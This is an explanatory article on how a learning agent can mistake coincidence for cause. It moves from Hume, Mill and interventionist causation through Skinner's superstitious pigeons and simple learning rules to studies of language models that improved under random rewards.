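# Telling a causal effect from a coincidence when an agent repeats what worked

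## What it means for an action to cause a reward

An agent learns from consequences when it comes to repeat actions that were followed by a reward. An agent is anything that chooses actions and changes its choices according to their results, whether an animal, a person or a computer program. A reward is the outcome the agent seeks, such as food or a finished task, or, in a learning program, the number that stands for that outcome. The agent's policy is the rule, or set of probabilities, it uses to choose its actions. The agent can learn without knowing why a reward came. An action that produced the reward becomes more frequent, but so can an action that merely came before it, as the psychologist B. F. Skinner reported of pigeons in 1948. Telling the two apart is a problem of causal inference, the study of how to draw conclusions about causes from observations.

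Suppose a program uploads files to a storage server, and an upload occasionally fails. After one failure, the program restarts the upload service and tries again, and the file goes through. From then on, it restarts the service before every retry. Retrying without a restart would have succeeded 70% of the time. This is the base rate, or how often the reward comes when the agent does not take the action. The program cannot learn the base rate under its new policy, because it no longer retries without restarting. Each restart also takes time and interrupts whatever else the service was doing.

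### From succession to difference

The program's first success is an example of contiguity, meaning that the reward came soon after the action, whether or not the action produced it. Contiguity strongly influences learners. In an experiment in *Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning*, people rated how strongly one event caused another. They gave higher ratings when the effect followed the cause 75% of the time than when it did so 50% of the time, but ratings fell as the delay grew from zero to 2 and then 5 seconds. Ratings for 75% and 50% also differed less when there was a delay. Whether a delay counts as long can depend on how the events are spaced. Pigeons learning that a lit key signalled food needed more trials when the food came later, but *Information, certainty, and learning* notes that the extra delay made no difference if the gaps between trials grew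 in proportion.

Rehn (2021), in *Free Will Belief as a Consequence of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed that most of the common algorithms in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error, simply gave more credit to the actions nearest in time to the reward. Such an algorithm would credit a restart that came just before an upload finished, even if the restart did nothing to help.

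In *Of the Idea of Necessary Connection*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1748) wrote that "One event follows another; but we never can observe any tie between them." When one billiard ball strikes another, we see the second ball move after the strike, but we don't see a power that moves it. On his account, repetition only gives the observer a habit of expecting the second event on seeing the first. Hume thought it rash to draw a general rule from a single case, as the upload program does. But a program that waited for more cases could still go wrong using his first definition of a cause, which is an object followed by another, where objects similar to the first are always followed by objects similar to the second. He restates this as "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed", but the two definitions are not equivalent. If plain retries worked every time instead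 of 70% of the time, a success would follow every restart, so restarting would meet the first definition. It would fail the second, because the upload would have succeeded without the restart.

An agent deciding what to do needs the second wording. The restart caused the success if, in the same circumstances, the retry would have failed without it. Rehn gives the learner's version of the question: "If I did A instead of B, would I still receive reward C?" Nobody can observe the answer for a single upload, because the program either restarted or did not. Over many uploads, the question becomes whether retries succeed more often with the restart than without it when nothing else differs.

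The philosopher John Stuart Mill (1843), in *Of the Four Methods of Experimental Inquiry*, turned this comparison into a procedure. His Method of Agreement collects cases in which an effect occurred and looks for the one circumstance they share. The program's log of successes is evidence of this sort, but both a restart and a retry came before each success, so the log doesn't single out either as the cause. Mill also warned that one thing may always come before another without causing it, as day comes before night. His Method of Difference takes two cases that differ in a single circumstance, with the effect present in one and absent in the other, and attributes the effect to that circumstance. Such pairs seldom occur naturally, but an experimenter can usually make one by introducing a single change into a familiar situation and watching what happens.

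Mill allowed that an effect may sometimes come from the means of making a change rather than from the change itself, though he thought other experiments could generally settle this doubt. A single pair of cases also can't show whether the change caused the effect unless the circumstances fully determine the outcome. If uploads succeed seven times in ten, testing the restart takes many pairs, because an upload could succeed with it and another fail without it by luck alone.

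### Setting an action and observing it

The modern descendant of Mill's idea is interventionism, an account of causation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward developed in somewhat different forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates it with a barometer. Atmospheric pressure affects both the barometer's reading and the chance of a storm, so a low reading predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one.

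Pearl's notation distinguishes observing a low barometer reading from setting one. P(storm | low reading) is the probability of a storm when the reading happens to be low, which is higher than the ordinary frequency of storms. P(storm | do(low reading)) is the probability of a storm when somebody sets the reading low, whatever the pressure, and it equals the ordinary frequency. In the same way, P(reward | action) is the probability of a reward on the occasions when an agent did act, while P(reward | do(action)) is the probability of a reward if an intervention made it act. An intervention sets the action by a procedure that does not depend on the circumstances, such as a coin toss.

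Atmospheric pressure plays the part of a confounder here. For an agent, a confounder is a circumstance that affects both whether the agent acts and whether the reward comes. Suppose that a second upload program restarts the service only when traffic on the storage server is light, and otherwise makes a plain retry. Suppose too that restarting does nothing, that half of all failures happen in light traffic, and that a retry works 90% of the time in light traffic and 50% in heavy. The average is still 70%. Over 200 failed uploads the expected results are these:

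| | Light traffic (100 failures) | Heavy traffic (100 failures) | Successes in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program follows its own policy | restart, 90 succeed | plain retry, 50 succeed | 140 |
| A restart every time | 90 succeed | 50 succeed | 140 |
| A plain retry every time | 90 succeed | 50 succeed | 140 |

Always restarting before a retry and never restarting both give 140 successes out of 200, so restarting does not raise the overall success rate. But in the program's log, retries succeed 90% of the time after a restart and 50% of the time without one, so anyone reading only the log would recommend restarting.

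Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate the same error with a lawn sprinkler whose running time depends on the season. If we look only at days when the sprinkler ran for ten minutes, we select certain parts of the year, which have their own amount of rain, and rain also makes the pavement slippery. If we instead set the sprinkler to ten minutes ourselves, the season no longer affects the sprinkler but still affects the rain.

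An agent that acts instead of only watching can still mistake a coincidence for a causal effect, because a free choice is not necessarily an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experimenter who checks the atmospheric pressure and then freely chooses to set the barometer to match. The barometer reading still predicts storms but does not cause them. Kaddour and colleagues report the corresponding result for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. When there are unobserved confounders, an option's recorded rewards differ from the rewards of setting that option by intervention, so an algorithm that maximises reward according to the record does not always choose the best option.

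In Woodward's version of the theory, a coin flip that decides whether the upload program restarts is a proper intervention only if it meets four conditions. The coin alone must determine whether the program restarts, overriding whatever normally triggers a restart. It must not affect the upload except through the restart. Nothing that affects the upload by another route may influence the coin, and the coin must not change the other causes of a successful upload. The second condition is a stricter form of Mill's doubt about the means of making the change. It rules out cases like the placebo effect, where giving patients a drug speeds their recovery although the drug itself does nothing.

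The causal effect is then a difference between two settings:

effect of restarting = P(success | do(restart)) − P(success | do(plain retry))

For the original program, the last term is 0.70 and the term before it is unknown. The effect of a restart depends on what it is compared with. Because a restart takes time, it might work better than an immediate retry but no better than a retry after an equally long pause. The effect also depends on the circumstances, since a restart could be useless for most failures but fix the few in which the service has hung.

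Philosophers have objected that this account is circular, since setting an action is already causing something. The objection is sound as a point about definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that interventionism cannot reduce causal claims to non-causal ones. The circularity is less of a problem when the theory is used to find out what causes what. An experimenter must already know some causal facts about the coin, such as that it doesn't affect server traffic, but can use them to learn whether restarts help uploads.

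### Contingency

Psychologists who study how people and animals learn from their actions use a simpler measure. Contingency, written ΔP, is the reward's probability with the action minus its probability without it:

ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

As *Context and Time in Causal Learning* explains, ΔP runs from +1, where the reward comes if and only if the agent acts, to −1, where the action reliably prevents it. Unlike a correlation coefficient, it has a direction, from action to outcome. If restarts add nothing in the original example, ΔP is 0.70 − 0.70 = 0. Success is then not contingent on restarting, even though it comes right after seven restarts in ten (high contiguity).

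*Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* describes the standard experimental manipulation, in which an agent first learns that an action brings a reward with a certain probability, and experimenters then add rewards that come without the action. The action can be rewarded as often as before, but ΔP, the probability of reward with the action minus the probability without it, shrinks. An agent that acts for the sake of the outcome should then stop.

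Mice respond when an action no longer causes a reward. In *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency*, researchers trained mice to press a lever for food, then began delivering the food at random instead, every 80 seconds on average. After eight days the mice pressed the lever significantly less than on the first day, though they visited the food tray just as often. The mice could learn from food that arrived when they had not pressed. The upload program has no such evidence because it restarts before every retry, so it cannot fill in the second half of the formula, which is how often the reward comes without the action.

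ΔP measures an action's causal effect only when an intervention has set the action. *Impaired awareness of action-outcome contingency and causality during healthy ageing* equates zero contingency with an action that has no causal effect, which holds in that study because the researchers controlled both probabilities themselves. The equation can fail in an ordinary log. In the log of the program that restarts only in light traffic, ΔP is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, but the causal effect is zero.

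### Four ways to precede a reward without causing it

An action can come before a reward and contribute nothing to it by any of four routes, each of which has a version in the upload example:

- Chance. On a day when only one retry in twenty works, the program's first restart happens to fall just before that one.
- A high base rate. The retry succeeds 70% of the time with or without the restart.
- A confounder. The program restarts only in light traffic, and it is the light traffic that lets the uploads through.
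- Bundling with another action. The script that restarts the service also renews an expired login token, and the new token does the work.

More experience helps in some of these cases more than in others. On the bad day, a program that keeps restarting will soon collect failures, and its first success will look like luck. When the base rate is high, more restarts don't correct the mistake, because successes keep coming for as long as the program keeps restarting. Animals handle a high base rate fairly well when they can also observe what happens without the signal or the response. According to *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, when rewards come at the same rate whether or not a signal is present, the learner credits the surroundings rather than the signal. With a confounder, a longer log only makes the misleading estimate of 0.40 more precise.

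Bundled actions can also mislead the program even when a coin toss decides whether to run them. If the coin decides whether to run the whole script, the program will correctly measure the script's effect on uploads with expired tokens, but crediting the restart would be a mistake. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* notes that when two signals always appear together in a conditioning experiment, one of them gets all the credit. When two actions always occur together, the record doesn't show which one caused the effect, so the program would have to try one without the other to find out.

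Accidents of this kind also lead to overfitting, where behaviour is fitted so closely to chance features of past experience that it does worse on new cases than its record suggests. If the program's first four restarts all happen to precede successes, its record is 100%, but only about 70 of the next hundred restarts will be followed by success. The program that restarts in light traffic has a 90% record, which would fall if it restarted at all hours. Overfitting is a separate fault from mistaking the cause, however. Once the original program's log has settled at 70%, it predicts future successes quite accurately, even though the restarts may do nothing to produce them.

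## How an accidental reward strengthens an action

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that when satisfaction follows an animal's response to a situation, the animal becomes more likely to respond the same way when the situation returns. He called this the law of effect. The law applies even when the response did not cause the satisfaction. It covers a lever press that opens a food tray, and also the upload program's first restart, which came just before a success that was 70% likely anyway. Accidental reinforcement is the strengthening of an action by a reward that the action did not cause.

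### Skinner's pigeons

Skinner, in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), argued that conditioning depends only on a reward closely following a response. He kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day, where a clock swung a food hopper into reach at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds. Nothing a bird did could bring the food sooner. Six of the eight birds still developed movements so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings. Another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two birds swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. The birds had shown little sign of these movements before the regular feeding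 began.

Skinner explained the movements by a loop:

1. The bird happens to be turning, say, when the hopper appears.
2. The food strengthens turning, so the bird turns more often.
3. Because it turns more often, it is more likely to be turning when the hopper next appears.
4. The new coincidence strengthens turning again and makes a further coincidence more likely.

The loop works best if the next feeding comes soon. Between feedings the bird turns many times without getting food, and these unrewarded turns weaken the habit (extinction). A pigeon's behaviour also becomes more varied as time passes after a meal. Two seconds after the hopper leaves, the bird is nearly always close to where it was, but after ten seconds it could be anywhere in the cage. A quick second feeding is more likely to come while the bird is repeating the movement. Skinner found an interval of 15 seconds very effective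 and one of a minute much less so. But once a bird had acquired a movement, he could lengthen the interval, in one case to two minutes, and the bird kept making the movement at the same rate.

One bird's habit began as a sharp movement of the head to the left and changed over many hours into a hop from the right foot to the left. Skinner counted the hops with a device under the bird, then turned off the clock so that no more food came. The bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped. When he restarted the clock, the hop came back. He extinguished the hop again and restarted the clock, and this time the bird began walking around the cage and never returned to hopping. This is the paper's best evidence that the choice of movement was accidental, because the same bird in the same cage settled on a different one, but it comes from only one bird.

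Skinner acknowledged that the pairing of movement and food is not entirely random, because a clock that delivers food every 15 seconds favours whatever pigeons tend to be doing 15 seconds after they last ate. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, notes that Skinner's paper omits details including the number of sessions, the exact intervals and the method of identifying responses. The only quantitative record in Skinner's paper is of the hopping bird.

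### Similar movements in different birds

If the strengthened movement depends on chance, different birds should end up doing different things. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) tested this in *The "Superstition" Experiment* by recording 16 kinds of activity second by second. Four pigeons received food regardless of what they did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. In the first seconds after eating, they turned, flapped their wings or pecked the floor, and these activities varied from bird to bird. But as the next feeding approached, all four eventually came to peck at the wall that held the food opening. Making the food depend on pecking a key hardly changed the pattern.

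Steele singles out one of these birds. For its first seven sessions, it had its head in the food opening for more than 90% of the last two seconds before food. Skinner's loop should have strengthened that response, since it was closest to the food. Instead, pecking at the wall, which had been infrequent, abruptly replaced it and remained the main response for the next 29 sessions.

Staddon and Simmelhag thought that pecking arose in anticipation of food, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal for food. They cited an experiment in which pigeons kept pecking a lit key that signalled food, even though a peck turned off the light and cancelled the food on that occasion. Pecking made food less likely in that experiment, so accidental reward is a poor explanation for the pecking.

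In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), Timberlake and Lucas again used Skinner's 15-second interval. Within two days, their first four pigeons behaved almost identically. The birds circled away from the hopper after eating, then moved back and forth along its wall, bobbing their heads, stepping and bumping the panel with their breasts. They did not peck the wall, which counts against part of Staddon and Simmelhag's explanation. Their shared routine did include several of the movements Skinner had described.

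Timberlake and Lucas also trained two new birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, so that these movements would often coincide with food once it came on a timer, giving accidental reward a better chance to strengthen them. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez's 2022 review, *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, the birds tended to develop similar movements along the wall anyway. So did birds that lost their food if they were near the hopper in the last three seconds of the interval. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent feeding elicits parts of the species' normal search for food. When they put the hopper in the middle of the floor, the pigeons circled it as if foraging on the ground. Ingvarsson and Fernandez add that chickens on similar schedules mostly scratched and pecked at the floor, as their wild relatives do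 when they forage.

Another way to test Skinner's account is to remove a real contingency. Several researchers trained pigeons to peck a key for food, then delivered food at similar intervals whether or not the birds pecked. At the switch, the birds were pecking just before food arrived, so on Skinner's account accidental reinforcement should have kept them pecking. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that pecking declined in many of these experiments, often to almost nothing. Pecking lasted longer in some experiments, but several of those used coloured or flashing lights, and a light paired with food can by itself make a pigeon peck.

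Evidence from people is also thin. In an experiment by Ono that Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe, 20 students could pull any of three levers while rewards arrived on a timer, and only three students developed consistent superstitious behaviour. People can also mistakenly believe they control an outcome and act on that belief, so even a stable ritual might come from the belief rather than directly from the reward.

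Skinner's loop therefore poorly explains which movements hungry pigeons make when food comes on a timer, though it may still modify them. Timberlake and Lucas found that making food depend on a response could change the movements within limits, and they cite studies in which animals kept responding after rewards stopped depending on their responses. Ingvarsson and Fernandez consider such effects rare and short-lived. The logic of the loop still holds for any learner that simply strengthens whatever came before a reward. It is easy to write a program that learns this way, though pigeons evidently do more.

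### A learning rule that locks in by chance

Linear reward-inaction is one of the simplest learning rules. When an action brings a reward, the rule moves that action's probability a fixed fraction α of the way to 1. When no reward comes, it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Suppose that the upload program uses this rule to choose between restarting and a plain retry, on a day when every retry works. Let p be the probability that it restarts. If it restarts, p rises by α(1 − p). If it makes a plain retry, the plain retry's probability rises instead, so p falls by αp. It restarts with probability p and makes a plain retry with probability 1 − p, so the expected change is:

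p × α(1 − p) − (1 − p) × αp = 0

On average, then, the program learns nothing, which is correct, because neither action is better. But every individual choice moves p. If p starts at 0.5 and α is 0.1, one restart raises p to 0.55 and one plain retry lowers it to 0.45. After two choices the possibilities are:

| First two choices | Chance of this sequence | p afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, restart | 27.5% | 0.595 |
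| Restart, plain retry | 22.5% | 0.495 |
| Plain retry, restart | 22.5% | 0.505 |
| Plain retry, plain retry | 27.5% | 0.405 |

The average of p is still 0.5, but the program has repeated its first choice 55% of the time. This is a small, exact version of Skinner's loop. Ten restarts in a row happen about 17 times in a thousand with this rule, compared with about once in a thousand if the program tossed a fair coin, and afterwards p is 0.83.

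The drift away from the middle continues until p is as good as 0 or 1. To see why, take the average of the squared change in p:

p × α²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × α²p² = α²p(1 − p)

The quantity p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and is zero only when p is 0 or 1. It equals p − p², and the average of p does not change, so each choice lowers its expected value by the average squared change in p. This multiplies the expected value by 1 − α². With α = 0.1, the expected value shrinks by 1% per choice and halves about every 69 choices, so p must approach 0 or 1 in the long run.

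The chance that p ends at 1 equals its starting value, because the average of p never changes and p ends at either 1 or 0. Of a thousand programs that start at p = 0.5, about 500 will end up always restarting and the rest will never restart. If they start at p = 0.3, about 300 will end up always restarting. Someone who looked at only one of these programs would see a firm preference and could easily assume that the program had learned something from experience.

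If retries succeed only 70% of the time, whichever action the program takes, the program still reaches the two endings with the same odds. The process is slower because failures leave p unchanged, so p(1 − p) halves about every 99 choices instead of every 69.

Now suppose that plain retries succeed 80% of the time and restarts 70%. The expected change in p becomes αp(1 − p)(0.70 − 0.80), which at p = 0.5 is a fall of 0.0025. A single success moves p by 0.05, twenty times as much. On average the rule moves p toward the better action, but an early run of successful restarts can still make plain retries so rare that the program never learns how good they are. A smaller α makes this less likely, because more choices then contribute before p gets near 0 or 1, but the program also learns more slowly.

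### Policy gradients and baselines

Policy-gradient methods, which developers use to train language models among other things, adjust preferences and let the probabilities follow. In a softmax policy, each action has a number for its preference, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that number. After each choice, the basic method changes the preference for every action a:

change in preference for a = α × reward × (1 if the program chose a, otherwise 0, minus the probability of a)

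If every retry works, one restart raises the preference for restarting by α(1 − p) and lowers the preference for plain retries by the same amount. Linear reward-inaction uses the same amount but adds it to the probability instead of the preference. Starting from p = 0.5 with α = 0.1, one restart raises p to about 0.525. The expected change in each preference is again zero.

In the long run, though, the gap between the two preferences never settles when the rewards are equal, so the program can eventually drift from one habit to the other. This can take a very long time. Once p reaches 0.99, the program chooses a plain retry only about once in a hundred times. The gap is then about 4.6, and each plain retry narrows it by less than 0.2, so the program needs more than 20 of them to get back to even odds.

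A common remedy is to subtract a baseline, usually the average reward, before each update. The program then learns from how much better or worse than usual the outcome was. On the day when every retry works, the program gets a reward of 1 whatever it does. The average reward is also 1, so subtracting it leaves zero and the preferences do not change.

Subtracting a constant baseline b does not change the average direction of learning. For restarting, the term in brackets is 1 − p with probability p and −p with probability 1 − p. Its average is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0, so multiplying it by b adds nothing on average. The same holds for any number of actions, as long as b does not depend on which action the program chose.

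When retries succeed 70% of the time, subtracting a baseline of b = 0.7 still leaves some noise. A success then counts as 0.3 and a failure as −0.7. At p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a successful restart raises the preference for restarting by 0.015 and a failed one lowers it by 0.035. These changes cancel on average, because 0.7 × 0.015 = 0.3 × 0.035, but not on any single attempt. The average squared step is 30% of what it would be without the baseline, so the program can still settle into a habit by luck, but does so more slowly.

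Nor can a baseline tell a program that always restarts how well plain retries would work.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, worked out what this leftover noise does in a related softmax update when a coin toss decides each reward. The effect depends on how strongly the policy already favours one action. With only two actions and small steps, random rewards on average make the policy more one-sided if the more likely action starts with a probability below about 82%, and less one-sided if it starts above that.

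### Language models that improved on random rewards

Language models provide another example. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model answers questions such as mathematics problems, a program checks each final answer, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. GRPO, a popular training method, samples a group of answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Because the group average is the baseline, the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward.

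In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with random rewards instead of checking their answers. Each answer, right or wrong, received a reward of 1 with probability one half, so the contingency between being right and getting the reward was zero. Even so, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised for mathematics, improved by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4% on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems. Training with correct rewards gave a gain of 29.1 points, and deliberately rewarding certain wrong answers gave 24.1. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, mostly gained little from random or incorrect rewards, or got worse.

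The size of such a gain depends on how fairly the researchers measured the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat the original model with a better prompt, such as one that includes a few worked examples. Shao and colleagues themselves found Qwen2.5-Math-7B so sensitive to its prompt that even meaningless placeholder text could raise its score substantially. A different prompt might therefore have produced part of the 21.4-point gain without any training.

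Random rewards produce no average push towards right answers, even when most of the rewarded answers happen to be right. Shao and colleagues point out that if most of the answers in a group are right, most of the unrewarded ones are right too, and the baseline turns a missing reward into a penalty. The share of right answers among those rewarded therefore can't explain why random rewards helped.

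Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code, although the model had no means of running it. Random rewards eventually raised the share to 95.6%. Of the answers with code, 60.9% were right, compared with 28.0% of those without. To check whether code caused the improvement in scores, the researchers forced models to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6.

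Writing code is probably only part of the explanation. Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding wrong answers only if they contained no Python, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved as much on MATH-500 as it had before. They suggest that training may also strengthen the model's other useful habits, such as avoiding repetition. This somewhat resembles the pigeons fed on a timer, whose movements came largely from behaviour they already had. Researchers disagree about why random rewards should favour a useful habit.

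#### Clipping

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO. The method can use one batch of answers for several updates, and clipping limits how far those updates can change the probability of each token (a word or word fragment). With the usual limit of 20%, a probability of 0.60 can rise to 0.72, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. They argue that because common tokens can gain more probability, clipping amplifies whatever the model already does often, even when the rewards carry no information.

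In one set of experiments, runs without clipping did not reproduce the rise in code and accuracy over 650 training steps. But when these runs were repeated with different random seeds, the model sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they trained the same model with coin-toss rewards. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it.

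Chen and colleagues also calculated that clipping is too weak to matter. It affected at most 0.2% of tokens in this model, and by their estimate the ordinary part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. This difference in size doesn't rule out an effect, because under random rewards the ordinary part is noise that averages out. Over n independent updates, noise grows roughly with the square root of n, while a steady push grows in proportion to n. If the whole correction pushed steadily in one direction, its total could match the noise after about 17², or roughly 300, updates. The conflicting training runs are better evidence against clipping, though they also suggest that a handful of runs can't settle the question.

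#### Contamination

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in reward checking, reports an experiment in which researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.60% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.80%. On a benchmark the models had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that random and otherwise misleading rewards switch Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

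The results on newer problems fit this explanation. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, while correct rewards raised them by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training data ended, the effects of weak and misleading rewards ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5, and correct rewards did clearly better. The gains might also have been smaller in 2025 because the problems were harder.

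Chen and colleagues object that similar gains appear outside the Qwen-Math family. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, improved on MATH-500 with random rewards, while the smaller and possibly contaminated Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much. The smaller model's result suggests that contamination alone is not enough to produce the gains. The Llama result does not show that the gains can occur without contamination, because Chen and colleagues say that the Llama model's base model and teacher both showed contamination on the same test.

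#### Model strength

Chen and colleagues propose instead that stronger models benefit because random rewards harm them less. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a problem, and 14 are right. A correct checker would give the right answers a combined 1.75 units of reward above the group average. With random rewards, the expected loss is all 1.75 units. If only 8 of the 16 answers are right, the expected loss is 4 units, and the loss also varies more from group to group. This would explain why the accuracy of strong models fluctuated less during training.

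But it does not explain why accuracy should go up. With 8 right answers, a correct checker would have given them 4 units, so the expected loss is again the whole signal. On average, right answers receive no net encouragement in either group. The formula is also symmetrical, so a group with 2 right answers has the same expected loss as one with 14. Chen and colleagues add that in strong models, a smaller share of the damage comes from groups where rewards for wrong answers outnumber missed rewards for right ones. That may make training safer for these models, but it does not push them towards right answers.

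The training results agree with the broad idea that a model's strength affects how it responds to random rewards. When trained with random rewards on harder AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated in accuracy without improving much, while two stronger models made steady early gains.

#### The same random rewards in two models

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it learns from. They took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general training on mostly web text and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more selected material. They trained both versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each combination. Before this training, the earlier version scored 2.5% on the test of synthetic arithmetic problems and the later one scored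 13.5%.

| Version that wrote the answers | Version that learned from them | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more on average from the same answers and rewards, so something about the learner must also help explain why stronger models benefit. Chen and colleagues' calculation attributes the benefit to the quality of the answers alone. Mao and colleagues describe the learner's contribution as ability that the model already has but doesn't yet use reliably.

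They also replaced the training problems with random tokens, which left no right answer to reward or remember. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem step by step, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, no measurement exceeded 23%. Together with the results on synthetic test problems, this is strong evidence that a model can improve without memorised test answers, but it doesn't show how much such answers contributed to Qwen's gain on MATH-500.

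The best runs are a poor guide to what usually happens. When the later version learned from the earlier version's answers, its best run gained 66.5 points, but the average gain over all 16 runs was 4.5, so the other 15 gained about 0.4 points each on average. When it learned from its own answers, the gains were less concentrated, and the average without the best run would still be about 11.7 points. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of these gains unresolved, partly because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

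## Why a run of successes does not show causation

Linear reward-inaction strengthens whatever came before a reward. A more careful agent could look for causes in a record of its results, but a record full of successes can still mislead it. If the record has no cases where the agent did not act, the agent has nothing to compare the successes with. And if the agent acts only in certain circumstances, those circumstances may explain the results.

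### The empty row

A record of actions and rewards fits into a table with two rows and two columns. Chow, Goldwater and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, give an example with 40 cases. Suppose that the action is taking a drug and the reward is recovery:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | a = 16 | b = 4 |
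| Did not take it | c = 16 | d = 4 |

The contingency in this example is:

ΔP = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d) = 16/20 − 16/20 = 0

Of the 20 people who took the drug, 16 got better, but so did 16 of the 20 who did not take it. Somebody who looked only at the people who took the drug would see an 80% success rate.

The upload program restarts the service before every retry, so it has data for only the top row of the table. If all ten of its retries succeeded, then a = 10 and b = 0, but c and d are both zero. The second fraction in ΔP is therefore 0/0, which is undefined. ΔP could be anything from 0, if plain retries always work, to 1, if they never do. With 70 successes in 100 restarts, ΔP could be anywhere from −0.30 to 0.70, so the program's record can't even rule out that restarting does harm.

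Having only a few trials without the action isn't much better than having none. Suppose the program restarts 95 times in 100 and makes a plain retry the other five times, and each attempt has a 70% chance of working either way. About one time in six, all five plain retries succeed, and restarting appears to lower the success rate by about 30 points. About as often, two or fewer succeed, and restarting appears to raise it by about 30 points or more.

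Agents often create such lopsided records themselves. Chow and colleagues note that people who can choose whether to give a treatment usually give it, which limits what they learn about recovery without it. People also commonly use unproven remedies for illnesses that usually clear up on their own, such as echinacea for colds.

Language models can also leave some options untried. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma2 models ten buttons with different average rewards and 50 presses per game. Over 64 games, the smallest model tried four of the ten buttons on average, and the two larger ones tried 6.5. With 20 buttons, even the largest tried only 45% of them. The models settled early on the best button they had found, so their results could not show whether an untried one was better.

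Training on rewards has had mixed effects on models' habit of repeating what worked. Schmied and colleagues found that it made their models explore more, though still too little. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models trained on similar tasks settled on one option sooner than the untrained model did. Within a single game, a trained model tended to choose the best option either almost always or hardly ever. Schmied and colleagues' largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the much larger models of 2026 may behave differently.

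### What ten successes are worth

Bayesian statistics can measure how little evidence the top row provides. The evidence ratio, or Bayes factor, is the probability of the results if the action helps, divided by their probability if it has no effect. An agent should multiply its earlier odds that the action helps by this ratio to get its new odds.

To calculate the ratio, we have to define both hypotheses. Under "no effect", retries succeed at a single unknown rate s, with or without a restart, and every value of s from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Under "helps", retries succeed at unknown rates r after a restart and q without one, and all pairs with r greater than q are equally likely. These pairs fill half of the unit square, so their probability density is 2.

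Now suppose that the program restarts n times, all n retries succeed, and it never makes a plain retry.

1. If restarting has no effect, the chance of n successes is sⁿ. Averaged over all values of s, this is 1/(n + 1).
2. If restarting helps, the chance is rⁿ. For a given r, the plain rate q can be anywhere from 0 to r, so r has density 2r instead of 1. The average of rⁿ is then 2/(n + 2).
3. Dividing the result of step 2 by the result of step 1 gives the evidence ratio, 2(n + 1)/(n + 2).

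Ten successes give a Bayes factor of 22/12, or about 1.83, in favor of an effect. A hundred give about 1.98, and no run of successes can raise it to 2. A program that started with even odds would be about 65% sure of an effect after ten successes and could never get past 67%.

Even this modest ratio comes from the assumptions about the rates. The larger of two randomly drawn rates is two thirds on average, so "helps" predicts more successes after a restart than "no effect" does. If we instead drew r evenly from 0 to 1 and then q evenly from 0 to r, the success rate after a restart would have the same distribution under both hypotheses, and the evidence ratio would be exactly 1 however long the run.

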